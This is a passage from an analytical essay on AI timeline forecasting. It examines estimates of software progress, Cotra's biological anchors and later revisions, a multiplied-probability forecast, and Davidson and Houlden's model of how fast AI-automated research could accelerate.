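Estimates also account poorly for post-training. In this second stage, developers adjust a trained network, for example by rewarding it for solving problems step by step. The 2024 estimate leaves post-training out. Ho's review puts the gain from early reasoning models at about tenfold on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* compares that gain to the Transformer's. But developers publish too little about post-training for anyone to calculate a reliable yearly rate. The only figure Ho found, 3-fold a year, is an informal estimate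 that Anthropic gave without explanation.

Reasoning models also make savings in training computation harder to interpret. Scher compares two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The later one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training computation, which would be a saving of about 40-fold a year. But the newer model writes out long chains of reasoning, and it costs more to use even though it is smaller. Part of the apparent gain in training efficiency therefore comes from shifting computation from training to use.

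### Falling prices measure something else

Better software lowers the price of AI, but so do cheaper chips and lower profit margins. The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens a model needs for it. People sometimes quote the falling price as a rate of software progress, but removing these other effects one at a time gives very different rates.

| What falls | Yearly fall |
|---|---|
| Price per token for a given ability | 37-fold (median) or 82-fold (weighted average) |
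| Price of completing a benchmark at a given score | 5- to 10-fold |
| The same for openly available models, after removing cheaper hardware | About 3-fold |

The first row is from Scher's appendix, and the other two are from a 2025 price study by Gundlach and colleagues that Scher cites. The first fall is much larger than the second because newer models tend to use more tokens per task. Restricting the comparison to openly available models reduces the effect of changing profit margins, since many companies can sell access to the same model.

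*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the last figure as 3.22-fold, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. The paper combines this rate with the 2.7-fold rate for pre-training into one baseline, partly because the two are close. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical forum post from 2026, argues that the agreement is a coincidence. According to the post, models became cheaper to run mainly because developers distilled ever better large models into small ones, which did not make the large ones cheaper to train.

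The sceptical reading of the numbers seems right, whether or not distillation explains most of the fall. Alibaba's two models show that one cost can drop while the other rises. Training cost is more relevant to estimating when human-level AI will arrive.

### How much of the progress is better data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, came out almost six years apart. If training efficiency had improved 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would have used its training computation about a million times more efficiently than GPT-2. But both are Transformers, and Ho, in a review for Epoch AI, finds it hard to believe that the differences in their designs could account for a million-fold improvement.

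One explanation is that the later models learned from better text. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that it is misleading to call all progress that computation doesn't explain "algorithmic". Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now filter them heavily, add text written by other models, and pay experts to write more. Surge AI, which supplies such data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025. Better data reduces the computation needed to reach a given score without requiring a new learning algorithm. The 2024 estimate can't separate better data from better use of the same data, as its authors acknowledged.

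Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the explanation directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building a model and one published collection of text, and trained small models using the combinations. They compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy tests. With 10^19 FLOP of training computation, the newest text gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain.

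Patel and Han also report a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year from changing both, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would give 44-fold, so the two kinds of improvement overlap considerably when measured in computation. Patel and Han nevertheless call them mostly independent, because their effects on test scores roughly add up.

Better data may matter less for large models. Bad text does more harm to a small network because it has little spare capacity. A large one can absorb more of it, and needs so much text that strict filtering would mean training on the same pages dozens of times. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study at 10 to 1,000 times the scale in which most older web collections differed in efficiency by at most a factor of three. Patel and Han also think that small experiments understate the value of better recipes, many of which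 are meant to keep very large training runs from failing. Their 12-to-3.7 split is decent evidence that data contributed a lot, but a poor guide to the split at the frontier.

A cheap copy of GPT-2 gives a similar picture. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open project, matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of computing. He puts the original cost, in 2019, at about $43,000. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests how this 600-fold saving might break down:

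6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (faster code) × 8 (better data) = 600

Excluding hardware's contribution, the gain is 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. Excluding data's contribution as well, it is only 1.4-fold a year. The post's breakdown is a guess that happens to fit the total, and its writer admits to having no experience training language models. The total is harder to dismiss, and it implies slower progress than most of the statistical estimates.

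If data explains most of the progress, the pace could change for reasons that have little to do with algorithms. Most of Patel and Han's collections are selections from the same crawl of the web, and developers can improve a fixed stock of text only so far by selecting from it. Patel and Han didn't test AI-written text, which could extend the stock. Millidge saw signs in 2025 that new algorithms were starting to contribute more, including changes to how Transformers handle memory and the success of reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning's success also owed something to data, because rewarding a model for correct answers works only once the model is good enough to produce some.

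### Improvements that depend on scale

The other explanation for the fast estimates is that some software improvements are scale-dependent, meaning they save a larger share of the computation in larger training runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* contrasts multi-query attention with layer normalisation. Multi-query attention reduces the memory a Transformer uses to store information about earlier text. It does little for small models but became important as larger models ran short of memory. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, helped the small networks of 2016 and still helps today's larger ones.

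Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by measuring individual improvements. They started with a small modern Transformer, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of the improvements were worth less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual gains, including the gain from replacing LSTMs (the networks that most language researchers used before the Transformer), gives 21.7-fold, but the measured gain from all of them combined was 7.9-fold. Improvements often fix the same problem, so the second one adds less. Including other studies' figures for changes that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test brought the total to about 76-fold.

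That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so they trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes to see how each improved with more computation. Every tenfold increase cut the LSTM's avoidable error by about 14% and the Transformer's by about 19%. At these rates, the Transformer's efficiency advantage nearly doubles each time the LSTM's computation grows tenfold. The advantage was 8-fold at one level of error and 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold efficiency gain from switching from LSTMs to early Transformers.

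The second scale-dependent change is in how developers divide computation between a larger network and more data. Under a rule from 2020, a developer with 100 times as much computation would make the network 29 times larger and use 3.5 times as much data. The "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 increases both tenfold. The two rules give similar results for small models and diverge for large ones, and by 2023 the correction was worth 3.7-fold. All the other changes together contributed 2.6-fold:

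352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The paper's own total, before rounding, is a 3,360-fold gain, or about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. The two scale-dependent changes account for 3.1 of the 3.5 orders of magnitude, or 88%.

Gundlach and colleagues put the remaining gap with the earlier estimate at only 6.5-fold, but they compare different periods. The 22,000-fold figure covers 2014 to 2023, while their own reconstruction covers eleven years. Over eleven years, a halving every eight months would give about 90,000-fold, which makes the gap closer to 28-fold. Better data could explain some of that gap, since their total excludes gains from data.

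The extrapolation is also very long, since their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and their largest runs used roughly 10^17 FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the 2023 budget. Changing the difference between the two rates of improvement by a quarter in either direction would make the total as low as 485-fold or as high as almost 36,000-fold. The figures have already changed between versions of the paper. A summary of the first version, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes 91% of the gains to the two changes at the larger budgets of 2025.

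The comparison may be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers have spent years learning to train large Transformers and far less time on large LSTMs. It may also be unfair to Transformers, which do best on long passages but process only 128 tokens at a time in these experiments. The factor of 352 doesn't seem reliable, but the finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale seems fairly secure, since others had seen something similar in speech recognition.

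If scale matters this much, measured software progress can continue even after people stop inventing better algorithms. Suppose Transformers were 50 times as efficient as LSTMs in the largest training runs of 2018 and 500 times as efficient in those of 2025. Comparing each year's models with LSTMs would show a tenfold gain, even if nobody had changed the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which the same series of models improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers. The gains also go mostly to developers with large budgets. For small training runs of 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have increased efficiency only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give.

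Some of what forecasters have counted as software progress therefore comes from growing computation, much as Moravec expected, and would slow down if computation stopped growing. But growing computation can't explain all of it. Ho points out in a review for Epoch AI that models improved considerably in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training computation, which he thinks better data explains more easily. Anyone who applies the rate of 10-fold a year to a future in which hardware stands still is assuming that most software progress doesn't depend on growing computation, and nobody has yet measured how much of it does.

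## Turning rates of progress into a date

To turn a rate of software progress into a date, a forecaster also needs an estimate of how far AI still has to go. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the most influential forecast of this kind in her 2020 report on "biological anchors". She estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. She then forecast how much computation developers could afford in each later year, and how much software progress would have reduced the requirement by then. Her probability that transformative AI arrives by a given year is the probability that the biggest spender can afford the required computation by then.

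### Cotra's biological anchors

Relying heavily on Carlsmith's review, Cotra took 10^15 FLOP/s as her median for the brain. She guessed that a neural network built with 2020 methods would need about ten times as much, 10^16 FLOP/s, to do the same work. Three more steps lead from there to the cost of training:

1. A network that performs 10^16 operations per second of thinking would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters.
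2. Going by the trend for smaller language models, a network of that size needs roughly 10^13 training examples.
3. If each example takes the network *H* seconds of thinking, training takes 10^16 × 10^13 × *H*, or about 10^29 × *H* operations.

Her own distributions centre on 10^30 × *H*, probably because she combined whole distributions and not just their medians.

Cotra was most uncertain about the value of *H*. A network trained to predict the next word gets feedback almost immediately, so *H* is about one second. A network trained to run research projects might have to work for months before getting feedback. Cotra split the possibilities into short, medium and long horizons, added three estimates based on other biological quantities, and gave each a weight.

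| Anchor | Training computation with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain's computation over 32 years of life | 10^24, before an upward adjustment | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, *H* up to 17 minutes | 10^30 to 10^33 | 20% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has information | Slightly more than the short horizon | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, *H* up to 12 days | 10^33 to 10^36 | 30% |
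| Brain-sized network, *H* up to 32 years | 10^36 to 10^39 | 15% |
| All animal brains over the course of evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | 10% |

The lifetime anchor got little weight because it implied that developers could quite possibly have afforded transformative AI already. The evolution anchor matches the corrected version of Shulman and Bostrom's lowest estimate, since 10^34 FLOP/s for a year is 3 × 10^41 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that the last row represents the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

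To project how much compute would be available, Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every two and a half years. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending to double about every two years after that until it neared 1% of the largest country's GDP.

For software, Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's finding that the computation needed for image classification had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years and capped the total gain at between one and five orders of magnitude. She reasoned that researchers can directly reduce the computation needed to reach a benchmark score, but can't do the same for a transformative model that nobody has trained. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post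 *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes Cotra as saying that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this than on any other main input.

Take 2040 as an example. Eight doublings since 2020 bring a dollar's worth of computation to 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, and the largest training run costs about $180 billion, so a developer can afford about 5 × 10^30 FLOP. Software that halves the requirement every two and a half years makes this worth 256 times as much, or about 10^33 FLOP with 2020 methods. That would pay for training with a short horizon, but for very little of the range above it. (Cotra's curves flatten as they approach their limits, so her own figure would be somewhat lower.)

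The full calculation gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. Developers might lack something other than computation, which would delay AI, or they might find a way to build it with less computation. She guessed that these possibilities roughly cancelled out. She thought a reasonable person could choose inputs that put the median anywhere from 2040 to 2080.

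### Revisions, and the input that was most wrong

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median to 2040 and raised her probability of arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35%, mainly because she reduced what she thought the AI would need to be able to do. She had pictured AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, including scientific research. She now thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because that would quickly produce AI with the remaining abilities. An AI that mainly writes code and runs experiments could be smaller and could learn from tasks with short horizons.

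Other changes pointed the same way. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, and some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters expected. Cotra also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had estimated.

Cotra counted the Chinchilla rule as a reason to expect AI later, even though it showed developers how to train better models with the same computation. Her method bases the size of the network on the brain, and the rule implied that a network of that size should be trained on more data. A commenter objected that the old training method still worked, so finding a better one could only bring AI closer. The objection seems right, unless AI needs a network about as large as the brain.

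A commenter on Astral Codex Ten later pointed out that none of Cotra's changes simply raised the rate of software progress. Underestimating that rate turned out to be the most important error. Astral Codex Ten compares the rates that Cotra and Davidson assumed with Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025. Software efficiency grew about 3-fold a year instead of the assumed 1.3-fold, and effective compute grew 10.7-fold instead of 3.6-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, software accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall in forecast effective compute growth. Most of the rest comes from training runs that lasted longer each year, which the forecasts left out.

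Alexander describes the distance to be covered as twelve orders of magnitude. That takes 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and less than 12 at 10.7-fold. Counting from 2020, the dates are about 2042 and 2032, a ten-year gap even before allowing for the slowdown Cotra built into her later decades.

Cotra's more recent forecasts don't rely on the brain in the same way. In January 2026, she wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that there was a 10% chance AI would be able to do nearly all AI research by the end of the year, and a 5% chance it would outperform the best human experts in every field. *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan…*, a summary of an interview, reports that she expected AI to beat the best people at any remote computer task in the early 2030s. By August, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI was reaching her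 January milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted, though she did not think this should automatically raise her probabilities for the extreme outcomes. She has warned in Planned Obsolescence that when the expected wait is only a few years, changing the definition of powerful AI can double or triple it.

### Which uncertainty matters most

With constant growth rates, the calculation reduces to one line. If physical compute grows 4-fold a year and software efficiency grows *s*-fold, then

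years to wait = log(gap) / log(4 × *s*)

The gap is the factor by which effective compute still has to grow. The gaps in this table are illustrative because nobody knows the real one. The software rates span the 80% range that Ho gave for Epoch AI.

| Gap in effective compute | Software 2-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold | 50-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 3.3 years | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 10^6 | 6.6 years | 5.6 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
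| 10^9 | 10.0 years | 8.3 | 5.6 | 3.9 |

The largest gap triples the wait compared with the smallest, whatever the rate of software progress, and the slowest rate makes the wait about 2.5 times as long as the fastest, whatever the gap. The gap therefore matters slightly more over these ranges, but the comparison is fair only if both ranges cover a similar share of the plausible values.

Matthew Barnett's 2023 forecast, *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future*, allows a fairer comparison. His central estimate of the training requirement was 10^32 FLOP using 2023 methods, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. The 80% range therefore extends almost four orders of magnitude in each direction. If the central estimate of the gap is 10^6, the range runs from about 10^2 to 10^10, and the longest wait is more than four times the shortest. By this measure, the distance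 still to go is clearly the larger uncertainty.

Uncertainty about the requirement also affects the date less when software progress is faster. If software improves 2-fold a year, each extra order of magnitude in the gap delays the date by 1.1 years, but at 50-fold a year the delay is only about five months.

*Takeoff speeds update* (2025) ran a similar test on Davidson's much more detailed model, which had predicted that AI could do all economically useful work around 2040. New figures for the growth of compute and software moved the date to late 2034. Separately, lowering the training requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32 moved it to 2032. Both changes together gave late 2028. The change to the requirement had the larger effect but weaker evidence, because it depends on a guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. According to the post, that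 guess is hard to ground in data.

Forecasts can still differ widely when their compute requirements are similar. A commenter pointed out to Barnett that he gave a 2% chance of transformative AI before 2030, whereas Davidson's model on aggressive settings gave about 28%, although their median requirements differed only by a factor of ten. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes less than a year, so most of the disagreement presumably comes from growth rates, definitions or how much AI helps with its own development.

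The assumption of 4-fold growth in physical compute may fail too. *Takeoff speeds update* estimates that this pace can last only until around 2030, because each company would then have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for the next generation of models. If physical compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, closing a gap of 10^6 would take 12.6 years if software improved 2-fold a year and 3.2 years if it improved 50-fold. The wait would vary by a factor of almost four, so the software rate matters much more once spending stops growing quickly.

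Using a single value for an uncertain rate also makes a forecast too confident. Astral Codex Ten reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation group Apollo Research, criticised Cotra's model for this. His rerun of the model, *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, gave 2025 to 2040 as the most likely period. For a gap of 10^6, a forecaster who uses a middling software rate of 5.5-fold a year would predict that AI arrives after four and a half years, with no chance of it arriving within four. If they instead treat the four rates in the table as equally likely, the chance within four years is 50%.

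### When software gains depend on scale

The formula treats growth in software and growth in computation as independent, but the gains from scale-dependent improvements such as the Transformer grow with computation. In Epoch AI's figures, taken from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16, or by a factor of about 1.8 for each quadrupling of computation.

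Suppose this held for the whole field, and researchers measured 3-fold software progress a year while physical compute grew 4-fold. Of that 3-fold progress, a factor of 1.8 would come from the growth in compute, and only 3 / 1.8, or about 1.7, from new software. This doesn't affect the forecast as long as physical compute keeps growing 4-fold a year. If that growth slowed to 1.5-fold, a forecaster who extrapolated the two trends separately would expect effective compute to grow 1.5 × 3, or 4.5-fold a year, and to close a gap of 10^6 in nine years. But the part of software progress that depends on scale would slow too, so effective compute would grow only about 3-fold a year, and closing the gap would take nearly thirteen years.

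These numbers come from two points in small experiments, so the size of the correction could easily be wrong. The correction would be smaller if most software progress came from better data.

Scale-dependence also makes the gap harder to define. Cotra, like Davidson, stated her requirement as the amount of computation needed with 2020 methods. If those methods would level off long before 10^35 FLOP, no amount of computation with them would match what later methods can do.

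### Does the brain tell us what AI needs?

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that developers will build AI by a different method from the brain's, possibly one nobody has thought of yet, and that the brain's computing power provides no information about how much computation that method will need. He was also suspicious of the dates these estimates produced. In the dialogue that Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reviews, he predicts that two years before the end of the world somebody will publish another biologically inspired estimate that puts AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 median was 2050, and Moravec's 1998 forecast also put AI about thirty years away.

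Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism was aimed at assumptions the report explicitly did not make. He defended a more modest use of the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. If matching the brain, or at worst repeating evolution, is enough to produce AI, then an unknown better method can only make AI arrive sooner. This reasonably answers anyone who thinks AI is centuries away, but it does little to defend a median of 2050, because Yudkowsky's complaint was that the better method would probably come first.

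Cotra estimated how much worse a network would be than the brain partly by comparing human inventions with natural ones, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph later objected, in a comment in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, that most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, so somebody making them in 2000 or 2040 would have reached much the same answer.

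This is a serious problem, because the forecast has to start from the requirement in a particular year and apply software progress from then on. Being wrong by twenty years about which methods the estimate describes changes the requirement 256-fold at Cotra's assumed rate of progress, and more than a billionfold at 3-fold a year.

Critics also disliked the way Cotra averaged her anchors. Most of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from tiny worms called nematodes. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the result. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026) disputes this. Averaging reduces error when each estimate is roughly sound. If five inputs are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, their product is typically wrong by a factor of less than five.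 But a method that uses worms' nervous systems to estimate how much computation AI needs may be wrong by any amount, and the more sensible-looking anchors came from the same method.

Alexander thinks no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind had appeared by February 2026, and that effective compute had described progress well. But he thinks Yudkowsky's reasoning was basically correct in arguing that AI would come before 2050 whether deep learning succeeded quickly or something replaced it. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* counts reasoning models as the kind of change Yudkowsky predicted. It cites an estimate that GPT-5 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in training, only two and a half times as much as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter replied that letting a model think for longer soon costs more than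 hiring a person, so the gain can't continue for many orders of magnitude.

The good fit of effective compute is weaker evidence for Cotra's method than it looks, because researchers calculate software efficiency after the fact, from the computation that new models turned out to need. Nearly any invention that reduces the computation needed for training will raise the measured rate of progress, even if nobody foresaw it. In 2020 Cotra could not have learned from any measurement that reasoning models were coming or how much they would help. Yudkowsky was right that the method could not supply this information, although he offered little to replace it. His clearest numerical forecast was an even-odds bet about 2030 with the economist Bryan Caplan, which Astral Codex Ten says he did not make entirely seriously.

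### Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps

A very different method breaks the forecast into events that must all happen by a fixed date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used it in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, estimating the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded. The contest judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%, defining AGI as AI that could do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at roughly human cost or less.

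| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running AI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and power production grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
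| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied the probabilities of ten steps and got 0.4%. They acknowledged that multiplying this many probabilities almost always gives a low number. Even if every step had an 80% chance, the product would be only 11%.

The usual danger with this method is treating the steps as unrelated. If five steps each have a 50% chance, multiplying them gives about a 3% chance that all five succeed. Now suppose the world is equally likely to be one where technology advances quickly and each step has a 90% chance, or one where it advances slowly and each has a 10% chance. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all five is about 30%, because success in one makes success in the rest much more likely.

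Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said they had allowed for this problem. They assumed, for example, that a world close to transformative AI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's world does, but would also face more regulation and a higher risk of war. It is hard to check whether they allowed for it enough. A world that has invented the algorithms and a fast way to train them has probably also had unusually rapid software progress, which should make AI cheaper to run.

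The 16% for running costs is the lowest probability in the table, and later evidence has weakened the case for it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the brain's computation at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times the 10^15 that Carlsmith thought would probably be enough. They gave an 80% chance that AI would need an amount within four orders of magnitude of their figure, which puts the bottom of the range at about 10^16. *Hurtling through 2026* estimates that a leading model uses perhaps 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, or 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 100 tokens a second, which is hundreds of times below that range. Such models can't yet do all human work, but by August 2026 several AI systems had earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Raising the 16% to 80% would raise the final probability from 0.4% to 2%.

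The contest's definition matters more. If the question is only whether AI will be able to do human intellectual work, at any price, the steps about cost, robots and mass production can be dropped, and the remaining probabilities multiply to 9%. The learning step is also debatable, because an AI may not need to learn faster than a person if thousands of copies can share what each learns.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's method includes risks that forecasts based on effective compute usually leave out. Cotra, for example, did not try to model events that might halt AI research. Their five steps about regulation, delay by AI itself, war, pandemics and depressions together have a 38% chance of going well. Cotra's 2022 forecast implies a probability of a little over 50% by 2043, and multiplying that by 38% gives 20%. The five technical steps in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's table multiply to only 1%. Most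 of their disagreement with Cotra is therefore about technology and how much of it the definition requires, and much less is about these risks.

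## What changes when AI does the software research

Forecasts that extrapolate software progress at a constant rate assume that research will keep producing results at the same pace, whoever does it. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so the rate may rise as they improve. Good described this feedback loop in 1965, but he didn't estimate how much each improvement would contribute to the next. Without that estimate, nobody can tell whether the loop would speed up progress explosively or only slightly.

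Yudkowsky's central question in 2013 was how much extra thinking a mind gains by spending its thinking on improving itself, and whether that gain is enough to find the next improvement sooner. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, note that he drew on chess programs, human evolution and economic growth, and expected an explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds". That range is so wide that his evidence evidently did little to narrow down the speed.

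Bostrom models the rate of progress as the ratio of research effort to recalcitrance, which is how hard further improvement is. While people do the research, effort grows about as fast as companies can hire. When AI does it, each improvement adds to the effort available for the next one. Progress then speeds up if effort grows faster than recalcitrance.

### Why the threshold is r = 1

Economists usually describe recalcitrance by its opposite, the returns to research. For software, *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once:

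software efficiency = (cumulative effort)^*r*

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort per month doubles as well. The time each doubling takes then follows in three steps:

1. To double efficiency, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before.
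2. After each doubling, the AI researchers work twice as fast in total.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2, or 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*), times as long as the last.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 7 years |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 8 days |

Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1. If *r* is below 1, AI researchers still make discoveries, but each one takes longer than the last. When *r* is above 1, the time between discoveries shrinks so fast that infinitely many would take a finite time. For example, if *r* = 2 and the first doubling takes six months, an infinite number of doublings would fit into 21 months. That is impossible, so *r* would have to fall at some point.

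Given this threshold, Thorstad's objection to Bostrom doesn't rule out an explosion. Recalcitrance may well have been rising, as he argued, but it can rise with every doubling and still allow an explosion, as long as it less than doubles each time.

### Estimating the returns

Davidson and Houlden estimated *r* for a future in which AI has fully automated AI research. They started with Epoch AI's estimate that each time the number of computer vision researchers doubled, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times. They then adjusted that figure for ways the future would differ from the past.

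| Adjustment | r after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI, so they doubled the figure | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Training runs stop growing, so researchers can't find improvements that only work at new scales | 1.7 |
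| By 2030, researchers will have used up some of the easier improvements | 1.2 |

They allowed for values up to three times higher or lower than 1.2, which gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that it exceeds 1 is 58%. Their conclusion that progress will "probably" accelerate is based on this figure, which depends almost entirely on the guesses in the table. Only the first value in the table was measured, and the adjustments almost triple it before bringing it back down.

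The correction for scale looks especially uncertain. Davidson and Houlden multiplied by 9/16, the ratio of Epoch AI's nine-month halving time for image classification to the 16 months OpenAI found with a fixed target. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest a somewhat larger correction. If larger training runs account for a factor of 1.8 in a threefold yearly gain, as in the earlier example, only 47% of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude, would remain once those runs stop growing. Using 47% instead of 9/16 (56%) and keeping the other adjustments the same lowers *r* to about 1.0, the threshold. The 47% figure also comes from small experiments and isn't more reliable than theirs, so a forecaster could easily choose either.

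Davidson and Houlden also estimated *r* without the doubling for capability, counting only improvements that let the same chips run more copies. They got between 1 and 2. This method avoids their most speculative conversion, from better thinking to an equivalent number of extra workers, but relies instead on rough guesses about techniques such as distillation.

### How much progress would fit into a year

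Full automation would give AI research a large boost before any feedback begins. Davidson and Houlden imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which multiplies research labour by 900. They estimate that software would then progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it did from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. Two ways of questioning AI researchers had implied speed-ups of 10 and 28 times, and a simple economic formula gave 15. They chose a lower median partly because weaker AI would already have made the easiest improvements by then.

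Software also can't improve forever. In their model, *r* declines steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. To estimate how far away that limit is, they guessed that training the first such AI would take about 10^28 FLOP, compared with roughly 10^24 for a human lifetime of learning. Matching human efficiency would therefore cut training compute by about four orders of magnitude, give or take two. An AI might also learn more efficiently than people do, because it could study for the equivalent of thousands of years, study only relevant material, learn from better teaching and pass what it learns directly to its copies. Multiplying their guesses for these and a few other advantages gave another 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, which they trimmed to 4 to 10 because some of the advantages might overlap. Together, the two steps give a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

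Research accelerates more gradually in the model than in the derivation above, because doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the pace of research. They get in each other's way and have to share the same chips. In the median case, doubling AI labour raises the pace by 23%, but ideas also become harder to find, which lowers it by 16%. The net gain is about 3.5% per doubling of software, compared with 12% in the derivation. The threshold for acceleration is still *r* = 1, but the pace moves away from its starting value much more slowly in either direction.

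Their formula shows how much *r* matters. By their measure, software recently doubled about every three months, where a doubling is any improvement as useful as having twice as many copies of the AI. If full automation makes this eight times faster, the first doubling takes eleven days.

- With *r* fixed at 1, software doubles 32 times in the first year, which is eight years of software progress at the old pace.
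- With *r* fixed at 0.7, it doubles only 15 or 16 times, or about four years' worth.
- With *r* fixed at 2, the doublings run away within four months, and how far software can improve depends on the limit.

An *r* near 1 sustains the initial boost for a year, and an intelligence explosion in I. J. Good's sense requires an *r* well above 1. If *r* starts at the median of 1.2, it falls below 1 once software has gone a sixth of the way to its limit.

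These probabilities come from running the model many times with different values. A year of progress here means a year of combined software and hardware progress at recent rates. Assuming that each contributed half, three years of this combined progress equals six years of software progress alone.

| Progress at the old pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
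| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

This 60% is a separate estimate from the roughly 60% chance that *r* exceeds 1. About three years passed between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT, so Davidson and Houlden expect a large change, but not one that happens in days. They think a thirtyfold speed-up would need a major new paradigm.

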